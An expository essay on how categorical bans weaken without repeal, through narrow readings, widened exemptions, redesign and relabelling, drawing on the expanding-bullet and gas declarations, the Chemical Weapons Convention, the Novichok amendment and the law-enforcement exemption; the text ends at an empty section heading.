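# How bans on technologies are weakened by redefinition and exemptions

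## What a categorical ban consists of and how it can weaken without repeal

A categorical ban, or bright line, is a rule that forbids a thing or an act outright, without weighing costs and benefits in each case. Governments have made such rules for weapons since at least 1868, when a conference in St Petersburg outlawed small explosive bullets, and lawmakers have since made them for police methods and commercial products. A ban can lose much of its force even if its text never changes. Officials may come to read one of its terms narrowly, or a manufacturer may alter a product until it falls just outside the definition. People drafting a ban therefore have a practical reason to ask how much its wording affects its chances of holding. They include those who now propose AI red lines, which are categorical bans on particular uses, behaviours or capabilities of AI systems.

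### Why lawmakers choose a flat rule

The usual alternative to a ban is a standard, which tells people to judge each case by some general aim. *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) compares a police officer told to ticket anyone driving above 55 miles per hour with one told to "ensure safe driving". The first officer only has to measure a speed, while the second has to decide what counts as safe on that road in that weather, and a driver cannot be sure beforehand what she will decide.

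Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared rules and standards by the effort and expense each involves. Rules take more work to write, because the lawmaker has to settle their content in advance. Standards take more work to follow and apply, because everyone who acts or judges has to work out the content afresh. Where people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are also more likely to comply with it than with a standard whose content a court will settle only after they have acted. By this reasoning, a flat rule is most useful where the same question comes up often.

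That argument fits traffic better than arms treaties, which have few parties and often no court to judge them. For rivals, the stronger argument is that a categorical ban is easier to coordinate on. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that two enemies could settle on "no gas" without talking, whereas "some gas" would have left them to work out how much, where and in what circumstances. Each side can tell whether the other has used gas, but not whether it has kept to a reasonable amount.

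A flat rule also shifts the power to decide. Schauer regards rules largely as a way to settle who has that power. An officer enforcing a speed limit, for example, has no authority to excuse a driver who seems careful. Even people who think a rule is too broad may have reason to support it. In Schauer's example, someone who believes that torture is always wrong except when the victim is himself a torturer might still want a ban on all torture, because the simpler rule would prevent more of the torture that person thinks is wrong.

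The drawback of a categorical ban is that it fits its purpose poorly. In Schauer's account, a rule is an "entrenched" generalization, meaning that people follow it even where doing so defeats its purpose. A minimum driving age of sixteen keeps some responsible fifteen-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless adults onto it. A restaurant sign reading "No dogs allowed" excludes a well-behaved guide dog but, read literally, allows a bear. Every such rule covers both too much and too little, and one that fits perfectly today may fit badly in circumstances nobody could have imagined when it was written.

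Kaplow separates the question of how closely a law fits its purpose from the choice between rules and standards. The fit depends on how detailed the law is, and lawmakers can write a detailed rule in advance just as a court can apply a crude standard afterwards. Drafters can therefore make a law fit more closely by adding detail, but each added clause gives later readers another term to argue about.

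### The parts of a ban

Six parts of a ban affect how durable it is. The first is its object, meaning the technology it covers. The second is the set of acts it forbids, which may include developing, making, holding, transferring and using the object; a ban on use alone leaves an army free to build a stockpile. Third, a ban binds only certain persons, such as the states that have joined a treaty or the police of one city. Fourth, it usually has exemptions for certain purposes, users or circumstances. The fifth part is who interprets the ban in disputed cases; in much of arms control, each government does so for itself. The sixth is the procedure for changing it, which covers amendment and, in most treaties, withdrawal.

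Drafters have five main ways of defining the object:

- A **list definition** names the banned items one by one, as in a schedule of chemicals.
- A **design test** turns on what the maker designed an item to do.
- An **effect test** turns on what an item does to people or things, whatever its maker intended.
- A **numerical threshold** turns on a measured quantity, such as a projectile's weight or a chip's processing performance.
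- A **use test** bans a technology only in a stated setting, by a stated user or for a stated purpose.

Many bans combine several of these. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, supplements a general-purpose criterion with lists of chemicals. Under that criterion, any toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose.

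The later history of the St Petersburg Declaration shows that the choice can decide whether a weapon is lawful. Its drafters used a numerical threshold, banning exploding projectiles under 400 grams. Trobec (2026), in *Old Laws, New Bullets*, a study for an organisation of European army commanders, calls the figure an arbitrary line between rifle and artillery ammunition. Aircraft and light armoured vehicles then gave armies a reason to want small explosive rounds, which spread widely after the two world wars, mostly without protest from other states. Lawyers now commonly read the prohibition as covering only explosive bullets for use against people.

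Even that reading leaves open which test decides whether a bullet is banned. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its study of customary law (the unwritten law that arises from what states do and accept as binding), describes the rule as a ban on the anti-personnel use of bullets that explode within the human body. The weapons lawyer William Boothby points out that this could mean bullets designed for use against people, bullets that someone intends to use that way, or bullets that in fact explode inside them. For example, a heavy machine-gun round might be built to pierce a light vehicle and burst inside it. If it hits a soldier and bursts in his body, it passes a design test but fails an effect test. Under an intent test, the result depends on what the gunner was aiming at. Boothby prefers the design test, and Trobec finds his case convincing because a round's design connects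 the rule to the task for which an army bought it. The British military manual reaches much the same result, since it permits explosive rounds for destroying equipment even though they may incidentally wound people.

### Five routes of erosion

Redefinition changes what people take a ban's terms to cover without changing the text. It is one of several ways a ban can weaken while staying in force, and the restaurant sign helps to distinguish them. Suppose the sign reads "No dogs allowed, except guide dogs".

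The manager might decide that "dogs" means dogs on the floor, so a dog on a lap may stay. This is a *narrow reading*. He might stretch the exception for guide dogs to cover any dog that comforts its owner, which is a *widened exemption*. If the sign instead banned dogs over ten kilograms, breeders might start to sell a dog of nine and a half, which is a *redesign* to fall just outside the definition. A customer who straps a guide-dog harness onto an ordinary pet is *relabelling* it, claiming a different category for the animal without changing it. If the sign binds only customers, a customer can have the delivery driver bring the dog in, which is the *use of an actor who is not bound*. Drafters sometimes try to block such moves with anti-circumvention wording, which extends a definition to items or practices altered to escape it.

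The five routes of erosion differ from open violation and formal withdrawal because the sign stays up and everyone involved can claim to respect it. An objector therefore has to win an argument about the sign's meaning before he can complain of a breach. An open violation, such as a customer walking in with a dog that the sign plainly forbids, gives others a definite breach to point to. Formal withdrawal, where the owner takes the sign down, is public, and treaties often require notice of it.

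Schauer offers a reason to expect these arguments to narrow bans more often than they widen them. An official who admits a guide dog despite the no-dogs sign seems to assert less authority than one who extends the sign to bears and pigs. Schauer warns that this impression depends on a view about which kind of official mistake is worse. Still, if courts and agencies share that view, they will narrow a ban more readily than they widen it, and a gap opened by new technology will stay open until someone amends the text.

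Narrowing a ban can sometimes improve it, as when a rule against dogs exempts guide dogs. Trobec argues that the 1868 ban on explosive bullets changed because of new military realities, not because of any rejection of its humanitarian principle. An explosive bullet carries energy that drives it into the target and further energy that bursts it, and he thinks the wrong lies in inflicting both on one person when either would have been enough. On that view, small explosive shells aimed at vehicles were never the real concern, and the 400-gram limit covered too much. Deciding whether a change improves or weakens a ban therefore requires an account of the ban's purpose, and the parties may not agree on one.

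### The 1899 declaration on expanding bullets

The Hague Peace Conference of 1899 adopted a short declaration banning expanding bullets. British soldiers in the colonies had complained that their new full-metal-jacket rifle bullet passed straight through an attacker without stopping him. In 1895 the arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, altered the bullet to expand on impact, and the "dum-dum" and its successors caused much larger wounds. Chas (2026), in *Against the laws of humanity*, describes the public outcry after their use in Sudan. The Swiss and Dutch delegations raised the matter at The Hague, and every delegation except the British and the American voted for the ban.

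The *Declaration (IV,3) concerning Expanding Bullets* commits its parties not to use bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body". This test concerns a bullet's effect, but the two examples that follow it describe how a bullet is made. One has a hard envelope that does not entirely cover the core, and the other has an envelope with incisions. The examples make the rule easier to apply, because anyone can inspect an envelope, while finding out how easily a bullet flattens in flesh takes an experiment. They also encourage readers to infer that a bullet with a complete envelope is lawful whatever it does to the body. The declaration forbids only use, so the parties remained free to make and store the bullets.

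Two further clauses limit the ban's reach. It binds the contracting powers only in a war between two or more of them, and it stops binding them once a non-contracting power joins one of the sides. Peoples whom European governments did not recognise as states could not become contracting powers, so the declaration's plain wording excluded colonial campaigns against them from the start.

This suited opinion at the time. Sir John Ardagh, the British delegate, defended the bullets as necessary against "savage races", which dismayed other delegates. A Russian delegate replied that such ideas were contrary to the humanitarian spirit of the age. Yet the German surgeon Friedrich von Esmarch, who had appealed to the conference to outlaw the bullets, thought them perhaps excusable in a war with "fanatical barbarians" and objected chiefly to their use in Europe. According to *Bullets That Do Not Kill*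 (Abbenhuis, 2026), the British government also used public diplomacy to justify the bullets, particularly for use against non-European and colonial adversaries.

It is harder to establish how much colonial powers relied on the limiting clause. Lena Trabucco, in an essay for the Hoover Institution, writes that many of them argued that the prohibition covered only wars among European nations, but she cites no source, and the declaration's text does not mention Europe. Britain, the power with the greatest interest in the bullets, did not need the clause because it did not join the declaration until August 1907. Chas reports that after 1899 the British had to manage publicity around their use of expanding ammunition with care, and that by the time they joined they had given up all plans to use it in combat. The declaration did not apply to the Boer War of 1899 to 1902, because neither side was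 a party to it, but public disapproval still restrained Britain. The *Daily Mail* praised the government for going back to the older bullet, and almost no newspaper defended the expanding one.

The effect test was also hard to apply. Critics of the ban had argued in 1899 that speed and weight caused most of the damage, and that every modern small-calibre bullet made terrible wounds. In 1914 W. F. Stevenson wrote in the *British Medical Journal* that Germany's new pointed bullet tended to tumble inside the body, causing grievous wounds. The declaration's wording does not cover a bullet that tumbles without expanding or flattening, whether or not its designers had the declaration in mind. During the First World War both sides accused each other of using illegal ammunition, and Cornish (2015), in *Expanding Bullets*, concludes that advances in design had by then made defining such ammunition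 very subjective. Coupland and Loye (2003), however, in *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning Expanding Bullets*, judge that states have widely adhered to the treaty and know of no alleged violation that has been proved. States may well have adhered to it, but when the definition is so open to dispute, a lack of proven violations is weak evidence that they did.

The ban has since widened in one respect. The Red Cross study treats it as customary law that applies to all states and to civil wars, which removes the limit to wars between contracting powers. The United States, which never joined the declaration, disagrees, and the Department of Defense maintains in its *Law of War Manual* that expanding bullets are unlawful only if they are "calculated to cause superfluous injury". It reads the same condition into the statute of the International Criminal Court, which repeats the wording of 1899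 almost exactly. The British, Canadian and Australian manuals condemn the bullets without that condition. In Schauer's terms, the American lawyers look through the rule to its justification. This turns a ban on a kind of bullet into a standard about suffering, which forbids only what the general prohibition on superfluous injury already forbids.

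## Chemical weapons: a ban defined by purpose, with lists attached

### The 1899 gas declaration and Ypres

The 1899 conference that banned expanding bullets also adopted the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, whose parties gave up "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops used no projectiles when they opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the French and British lines. According to Schummer (2018), in *Ethics of Chemical Weapons Research*, the attack released about 168 tons of gas, killed hundreds of people and probably wounded thousands.

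Three details of the wording left room for gas warfare. The word "projectiles" did not cover gas cylinders standing in a trench. The phrase "sole object" exempted ordinary explosive shells, which also give off fumes. German jurists used it to defend gas shells that also scattered fragments, as the legal historian Miloš Vec recounts in a chapter of Friedrich, Hoffmann and colleagues' *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (2017). The word "gases" was also open to argument. French troops used tear-gas grenades in August 1914, and Schummer points out that France could have called the filling a liquid, since it became airborne only when the grenade exploded.

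The Hague regulations on land warfare contained a broader rule than the declaration, banning "poison or poisoned weapons" however an army delivered them. Schummer considers the chlorine attack a clear violation of that rule, though not of the declaration. German writers argued that gas was not "poison". In 1918 the French jurist Antoine Pillet similarly argued that the rule covered only liquids and solids, because the Hague conference had dealt with gas separately. If Pillet was right, the declaration weakened the law, because it took gas out of the general rule on poison and banned it only in projectiles.

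In addition to the argument about wording, Vec lists German claims that the Hague treaties did not apply to this war, that gas caused no unnecessary suffering, that Germany faced an emergency, and that it was only retaliating for French gas. The last claim fits badly with the others, because a reprisal is an act that would be unlawful if the enemy had not broken the law first. Anyone who pleads reprisal therefore accepts that the ban was in force.

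When a member of the British parliament asked whether any convention forbade gas that did not come from a projectile, Harold Tennant, a junior war minister, replied that the declaration's terms covered only projectiles. But he added that the drafters had obviously aimed at the spread of the gas, not the means of spreading it, according to Hansard (1915), the official record of debates. Some later writers accept the narrow reading. *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons*, a teaching text on non-proliferation, says the attack circumvented the ban because the chlorine came from cylinders.

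Better wording, however, probably would not have prevented the attack. Historians have found no document that explains the German decision, and most of the legal arguments date from after the war. Fritz Haber, the chemist who directed the gas programme, told a parliamentary committee in 1923 that the chief of staff had apparently reviewed the law himself and found no obstacle, but Haber was an interested party. The loophole gave Germany a defence, but the declaration also failed to prevent the use of gas shells, which it had been written to cover. Both sides later fired them in great numbers, including 75,000 fired by the British at Messines in June 1917. When the Red Cross appealed to the warring powers in 1918 to give up gas, the Allies called their own use a reprisal.

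### From the Geneva Protocol to a purpose test

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed the textual gaps. It forbids armies to fight with poisonous gases or with "all analogous liquids, materials or devices", so it applies however the poison is delivered and whatever its physical state. The word "analogous" is an early example of wording that guards against circumvention. But the Protocol forbids only use, so governments could still make and store chemical weapons. Many also joined with reservations that kept a right to retaliate with them, so for those governments the Protocol worked as a promise not to use gas first.

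The drafters banned only use because a subcommittee of experts at a disarmament conference in Washington in 1921–22 had judged limits on manufacture unworkable. Industry had growing peacetime uses for several of the war gases. The experts thought the only practical rule was a ban on gassing cities and other large groups of civilians. American diplomats overruled them with a resolution based on the peace treaty with Germany, and the Geneva Protocol took its language from that resolution.

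The problem of peacetime uses remained. According to *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, an essay on the disarmament blog The Trench, technical committees of the League of Nations took several more years to work out an answer. They defined a chemical weapon by the purpose for which someone holds the chemical. This definition became the general-purpose criterion, which first appeared in full in a draft treaty for the disarmament conference of 1932–34. That conference failed, but negotiators later built the same idea into the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

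### Article II, clause by clause

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in April 1997, and 193 states had joined by 2019. Its first article forbids them to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons under any circumstances, whereas the Protocol banned only their use in war. Article II defines chemical weapons.

The definition begins with the *toxic chemical*, meaning any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals through its chemical action on life processes. This is a very wide test based on effect. The chemical's origin and method of production make no difference, so a poison extracted from a plant also counts. The main limit is that the harm must come from toxicity. Schummer criticises the definition as narrow because this limit excludes napalm, which kills by burning and suffocation.

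On its own, this clause would turn every chlorine plant and many pharmacies into arsenals. The *general-purpose criterion* prevents that. Toxic chemicals, and the precursors from which people make them, are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The Convention permits four groups of purposes:

- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful activities
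- protection against chemical weapons, such as testing gas masks
- military purposes that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare, such as some rocket fuels
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control, an exemption whose limits governments still dispute

The declaration of 1899 also defined its ban by purpose, but it covered a shell only if spreading gas was its sole object, so a shell with any second purpose fell outside the ban. The Convention prohibits by default, so it covers new poisons and new ways of spreading them without an amendment.

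The third element requires the *types and quantities* of a chemical to be consistent with the permitted purpose. A waterworks may hold tons of chlorine because it needs that much to disinfect water. A laboratory that tests gas masks may hold a nerve agent, but only in the small amounts needed for testing. A pesticide factory that stores nerve agent violates the condition on type, because farmers have no use for it. A holder therefore cannot escape the ban merely by claiming a peaceful purpose.

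Article II also covers munitions and devices specifically designed to cause harm by releasing toxic chemicals, and equipment specifically designed for use with them. Each part of the definition applies separately, so an empty gas shell is a chemical weapon, and so is the agent that an army keeps in a tank elsewhere. The cylinders at Ypres were ordinary commercial ones and might well have fallen outside the clauses that depend on design. Under the modern definition, the chlorine inside them would still have been a chemical weapon once the German army intended to release it on soldiers.

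### What the schedules do

The Convention's Annex on Chemicals contains three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers the most toxic chemicals with a history as weapons and some of their immediate precursors. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals that pose a risk but have more commercial uses. The schedules determine what governments must declare and where inspectors go. The annex states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", and chlorine, the gas used at Ypres, is on none of them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Convention, reprints the annex's statement in its *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019).

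The schedules are still easily mistaken for the ban because they are part of the treaty and name substances, whereas the general-purpose criterion names none. They also shape the daily work of applying the Convention. A customs officer or licensing clerk can check a name against a list but has no ready way to check an intention. Alexander Kelle, a former OPCW official, observes in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022) that people with general oversight duties tend to favour lists. The lists are harder to use than they look, because some entries describe whole families of molecules with no fixed number of members, and it takes a chemist to tell whether a substance belongs to one.

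National laws can repeat the same confusion. Governments have to turn the Convention into licences, offences and penalties, and the schedules are convenient to copy. If a statute's offences cover only scheduled chemicals, the ban in that country is defined by a list instead of by purpose. A copied list can also go out of date. When the schedules changed in 2020, the OPCW told member states to review how their laws regulated scheduled chemicals and to decide how to bring in the additions. Some statutes avoid the delay by defining the Convention to include later amendments to its annexes.

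### The Novichok amendment

In March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had reportedly developed. A second poisoning with the same substance in nearby Amesbury that June killed one person. Laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, which the ban covered even though it was not on any schedule.

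The attack was nevertheless illegal under the Convention when it happened, because the substance was a toxic chemical and poisoning a man is not a permitted purpose. Britain told the OPCW's Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, that Russia was highly likely to be implicated and had for years failed to declare weapons programmes dating from the 1970s. Russia called the accusations unfounded and denied carrying out the attack, whereas German jurists after Ypres had argued that Germany's use of gas was legal.

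The substance's absence from the schedules did weaken verification, because the routine duties that come with a Schedule 1 listing did not apply to it. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) sets out those duties. A government must declare the location and technical description of each facility that works with a listed chemical, and must do so at least 180 days before a new facility starts operating. It must also report every year on past and planned activities, agree inspection terms with the OPCW, and give notice when it transfers the chemical to another state.

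Listing a chemical also makes concealment easier to challenge, which matters because a government would presumably not declare a secret weapons programme. If inspectors find undeclared work on a Schedule 1 chemical, they can record the omission and require a correction without first showing what the work was for. If the chemical is unlisted, the accuser has to argue about purpose from the start.

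Listing also helps laboratories. In 2011, the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board looked into reports of these agents and found nothing to confirm them. After Salisbury, it recommended adding reference data on the new agents to the OPCW's database so that laboratories could identify them in samples. Data on several of the listed chemicals were added after the amendment.

The United States, Canada and the Netherlands made the first formal proposal to change the schedules in October 2018. It described two broad families of chemicals, which by one estimate in Kelle covered some 300 billion possible molecules, even before counting certain variants. Russia objected that the proposal would cover substances of low toxicity and could still miss other kinds of agent. In November, Russia proposed five groups of its own, most of them much narrower and one unrelated to Novichoks. These groups were more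 exact, but they were easier to evade by slightly altering a molecule, a gap the first proposal had kept small by covering too much.

In January 2019 the Executive Council approved the three-country proposal by consensus, though Russia dissociated itself from the decision. In February the Council voted down the Russian package, largely because the OPCW's staff had found that one of the five groups did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Member states have 90 days to object to such decisions. Russia objected to the approval and Burundi to the rejection, which sent both proposals to the full conference of member states.

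McLeish (2020) reports in *Chemical arms control and disarmament* that Russia dropped the disputed group in September. On 27 November 2019 the conference adopted both proposals by consensus. The changes came into force on 7 June 2020, 180 days after the OPCW's head notified the members. They were the first changes to the schedules since the Convention began.

That sequence ended more than two years after the Salisbury attack, even though every government involved said it wanted some amendment. If the ban had covered only the chemicals listed in the schedules, possessing the substance would have been legal throughout that time.

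The new lists soon proved incomplete. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another Novichok nerve agent. The OPCW found that it shared features with the chemicals just added to Schedule 1 but did not fall under any entry. Even if the poisoners chose it for that reason, they gained no legal advantage, because the general-purpose criterion covered it as it had covered the Salisbury agent.

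The researchers Stefano Costanzi and Gregory Koblentz had criticised both the three-country and the Russian proposals for leaving some types of agent uncovered. After the Navalny case they considered further amendments to both the schedules and the export-control list of the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinate controls on chemical exports. Adding agents to these lists would extend declaration and licensing requirements to more chemicals. But Kelle argues that amendments can only help verification catch up with agents already identified, and that no list will ever be complete.

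### The problem of proving intent

A definition based on purpose is hard to apply because purpose is in someone's mind. Kelle asks how an official responsible for compliance can know whether a holder intends to use a chemical as a weapon. Two governments might disagree about the same stock of a toxic chemical, and checking it against a list would not settle the disagreement.

The main reply is that holders leave evidence of their intentions. A government that claims to make a chemical for industry should have customers, shipping records and a plant of suitable size. Inspectors can compare a stock with what the declared activity consumes, and a large surplus, or a type of chemical the activity doesn't use, is evidence against the claim. The Convention also limits each state to a total of one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals, the most dangerous substances, for permitted purposes. This list and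 numerical limit make the general definition easier to enforce.

This reply is more convincing for arsenals than for assassinations. Stocks large enough to cover a battlefield are hard to explain as research, but a poisoner needs so little agent that a laboratory can plausibly hold that much to test antidotes. Schummer calculates that the amounts the Convention allows for research could in theory kill almost a billion people, and he reports that at least eighty countries run such research units. Counting stocks will not show which of them has prepared a dose for a murder.

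Once a poison has been used, intent is rarely in doubt and the dispute is about who was responsible. The Convention has procedures for that dispute, but they depend on governments' willingness to use them. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other states formally asked Russia to clarify the Navalny poisoning. Russia replied with a long set of documents that did not address their questions and accused four European governments of misusing the Convention. Any of the 45 states could then have requested a challenge inspection, which requires a member state to admit inspectors at short notice, but none had done so by the time Kelle wrote in 2022. Kelle doubts an inspection would have settled who was responsible and is certain it would have divided the members further.

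Kelle also worries that, in the longer term, the norm against possessing and using chemical weapons may weaken if governments come to regard poisons as useful for assassination. Negotiators in the 1980s were thinking mainly of war between states, so he recommends that the member states reaffirm that the general-purpose criterion applies beyond such wars. This would not require an amendment, because the criterion already applies more broadly under the existing text.

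Syria is a case of open breach, which is a different problem. It joined the Convention in 2013, and in 2019 the OPCW's investigators were examining nine chemical attacks there between 2014 and 2018. In several cases they later found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin, which is on Schedule 1, or chlorine, which is not. The Syrian government denied using chemical weapons, rejected the investigating team's legitimacy and refused its coordinator a visa. Russia maintained that the decision to create the team went far beyond the Convention and encroached on the powers of the UN Security Council. The objections that McLeish records were about who had the authority to investigate and assign blame, and did not depend on a narrower reading of "chemical weapon".

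## Tear gas and incapacitating chemicals: the law-enforcement exemption

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use tear gas but forbids armies to fight with it. Most uses are clearly either policing or warfare, but some are harder to classify, such as when soldiers quell a riot in a prison camp or police storm a building held by armed militants. Governments have disagreed for decades about such cases, and about whether police may use chemicals stronger than tear gas.

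### Three clauses and their undefined terms

Article II of the Convention ends its list of permitted purposes with "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". It defines a *riot control agent* as a chemical not listed in the schedules that quickly causes irritation or disabling effects, which disappear soon after exposure ends. Article I bars member states from using riot control agents "as a method of warfare".

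CS, a common tear gas, can incapacitate people for a short time, so it counts as a toxic chemical. Only the law-enforcement exemption keeps a CS grenade from being a chemical weapon. A police force may hold thousands of these grenades, but an army breaks Article I if it drops one into an enemy trench. The Convention requires a government to tell the OPCW the name of each chemical it holds for riot control, but not how many grenades it has or where it keeps them.

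The Convention does not define "method of warfare". The phrase might cover any use against enemy fighters in an armed conflict, or only use meant to gain a military advantage. The Convention also does not define "law enforcement". An occupying army keeps order in foreign towns, and the word "domestic" limits only riot control, so a government could claim that other kinds of law enforcement extend beyond its borders. The word "including" implies that riot control is only one kind of law enforcement, but it does not settle which chemicals police may use for the others.

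There is a good case for an exemption. Without one, governments would have to destroy their police stocks of tear gas. Officers facing a violent crowd or a gunman in a locked room would have fewer choices between doing nothing and shooting. Fewer governments might have joined, since many would have been reluctant to give up tear gas at home for a treaty about war, and some use drugs to execute prisoners.

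Botswana's statute is worded more tightly. As reproduced in Botswana Laws' *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition)*, it exempts only "law enforcement purposes within the State", which closes one of the gaps by excluding law enforcement abroad. Similar wording might have been much harder to get into the treaty, because at least one major government wanted to keep using tear gas in some military operations abroad.

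### The American reading of "method of warfare"

American forces used large amounts of CS in Vietnam, often to drive fighters out of tunnels and bunkers. In 1969 the UN General Assembly voted 80 to 3 that the Geneva Protocol covered all chemical agents of warfare. The United States voted against, maintaining that the Protocol did not cover tear gas. President Nixon had by then given up the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemical weapons, but the declassified *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970) records that his pledge left out riot control agents and herbicides.

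President Ford went further in *Executive Order 11850* (1975). He promised that American forces would not be the first to use tear gas and similar agents in a war, apart from "defensive military modes to save lives", and gave four examples of what he was keeping:

- controlling riots, including riots by prisoners of war, in areas under direct American military control
- reducing civilian casualties when an enemy uses civilians to screen an attack
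- rescuing downed aircrews, passengers and escaping prisoners in remote areas
- protecting convoys behind the front from rioters, terrorists and paramilitary groups

The list is not exhaustive, because it is introduced by the words "such as". The order's main safeguard is a procedural rule in its first section, which forbids American forces to use these agents in war without the president's advance approval (White House, 1975).

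The Chemical Weapons Convention followed eighteen years later, and its ban on tear gas as a method of warfare appeared to conflict with parts of the order. In 1994 President Clinton told the Senate that, under the prevailing international understanding, where combatants and civilians were mixed together the ban ruled out using tear gas to rescue aircrews or against attackers hiding behind civilians. The Senate did not accept this, and its 1997 resolution approving the Convention barred the president from altering Ford's order. The resolution also required him to certify that American troops could use riot control agents, even against combatants, in certain peacekeeping operations.

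The American position depends on reading "method of warfare" to mean offensive use, so that gas meant to save lives does not count. This reading is convincing for a riot in a prison camp, where soldiers are doing police work even during a war, but much less so for the rescue of a pilot under fire, because the people breathing the gas would be enemy soldiers in combat. Ford's order itself presents all four uses as exceptions to a promise about conduct "in war".

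Other governments have read the ban more strictly. Britain argued in 1970 that CS fell outside the Geneva Protocol, but by the time of the invasion of Iraq in 2003 its defence secretary, Geoff Hoon, told parliament that British forces would not use riot control agents in any military operation or on any battlefield. One reason for a strict reading is the risk of escalation. Troops who see a cloud drifting towards them cannot tell at once whether it is tear gas or something lethal, and may retaliate as if it were lethal.

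### The Moscow theatre siege

On 23 October 2002 about forty Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in the Dubrovka theatre in Moscow. They had guns and explosives, and they demanded that Russian troops leave Chechnya. Three days later Russian special forces released an aerosol into the hall to knock everyone out, then stormed the building and killed the militants. About 130 hostages died, nearly all from the aerosol and the inadequate medical care that followed.

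Russia's health minister said the aerosol was based on derivatives of fentanyl, a powerful opioid painkiller, but the government did not publish its composition. In 2012 James Riches and colleagues at a British government defence laboratory published an analysis of clothing from two British survivors and urine from a third. They found two opioids on the clothing: carfentanil, which vets use to sedate very large animals, and remifentanil, a surgical anaesthetic. The urine contained a breakdown product that probably came from carfentanil. They could not establish the proportions of the mixture.

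Neither drug is a riot control agent. Tear gas irritates the eyes and airways, and the effect soon wears off in fresh air, whereas these opioids act on the brain and can stop a person breathing. The operation was therefore lawful under the Convention only if the law-enforcement exemption covers toxic chemicals other than riot control agents.

Those who think the exemption covers more than tear gas can point to the word "including" in its text. The drafters also used the defined term "riot control agent" in Article I but not in the exemption. The drugs used in executions are another reason to think the drafters meant to allow more than tear gas. Even on this reading, the police could not use nerve agents, because separate rules limit Schedule 1 chemicals to research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes.

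The opposing argument is that if police may use any unscheduled poison, it makes little sense for the treaty to define riot control agents as chemicals whose effects pass quickly. Governments would also be able to keep stronger chemicals for other police work without naming them, even though they must name the ones they hold for riot control. And a government that stockpiled incapacitating weapons for its police would have them ready for its army.

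A third possibility is to accept that the exemption is wide and apply the requirement that the types and quantities of chemicals fit the purpose. In Moscow the purpose was to rescue hostages, and the aerosol contributed to the deaths of about one in seven of them, which suggests that the type or quantity was wrong. But the militants had threatened to blow up the hall, and most of the hostages survived. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights accepted the decision to use the gas, partly because of that danger, but found that Russia had violated the right to life by planning the rescue and medical care so badly. The court was applying the European Convention on Human Rights, so its ruling did not settle what the Chemical Weapons Convention allows.

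### The 2021 decision on aerosols

Australia, Switzerland and the United States led an effort to settle the question for aerosols like the one used in Moscow. Russia opposed it, and said in a November 2018 paper that the Convention did not regulate police use of aerosolised chemicals that act on the central nervous system. In 2020 Russia asked the member states to define "law enforcement purposes" and other terms first, and then to amend the treaty formally (Dando 2020). The request for definitions was reasonable, since the terms were unclear. But a formal amendment fails if a single member state votes against it, so the procedure would have given Russia a veto.

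The draft had 32 sponsors in March 2021, when Russia circulated its *Questions and Answers Regarding the Proposal to Prohibit the Aerosolised Use* (2021). By the end of November it had more than 50, according to Switzerland's argument for the measure, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Heinz Walker-Nederkoorn* (2021). The conference of member states adopted it on 1 December.

The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) states that using these chemicals as aerosols "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The reasoning is mostly about dosage. The OPCW's scientific advisers had found that the chemicals can have a very low safety margin in aerosol form, because they spread unevenly, people react differently to them, and they have to work fast. In a theatre, for example, a dose strong enough to stop a militant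 at the back before he reaches a detonator may kill a hostage sitting near a vent. The decision also cites the requirement on types and quantities, so it is framed as an application of the existing text.

Under a further paragraph, munitions specifically designed to release these chemicals as aerosols count as chemical weapons, so governments are barred from developing or stockpiling them as well as from using them. The US State Department, in a statement carried in Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*, said that countries could no longer hide work on an offensive capability "under the guise" of law enforcement.

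It is less certain that the decision binds the states that opposed it. It passed by 85 votes to 10, with Russia among the ten. Fewer than half of the 193 members voted in favour, but the Convention requires only two-thirds of those present and voting, and it lets the conference decide any question within its scope. However, the conference adopted an understanding of the treaty and did not amend it. In general treaty law, a later agreement on what a treaty means carries special weight when all the parties share it. The International Court of Justice applied that principle in 2014, when it declined to treat whaling commission resolutions as such an agreement because Japan had not supported them. Law in Action's *Treating People Like Roaches* therefore warns that the ten opponents may not feel constrained. The decision gives other governments a strong basis for calling a repeat of the Moscow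 operation a breach, but Russia can still argue that it never accepted that interpretation.

The decision also leaves gaps. It covers only aerosols, not darts or injections, and only chemicals that act on the central nervous system. It does not settle whether police may use other toxic chemicals that are not riot control agents. The understanding depends on the current state of science, so the conference told its advisers to keep reviewing the field. A government that developed a safer aerosol could therefore ask to reopen the question. The decision does not affect the American uses of tear gas in war, which may have made it easier for the United States to sponsor.

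### Tear gas grenades in Ukraine

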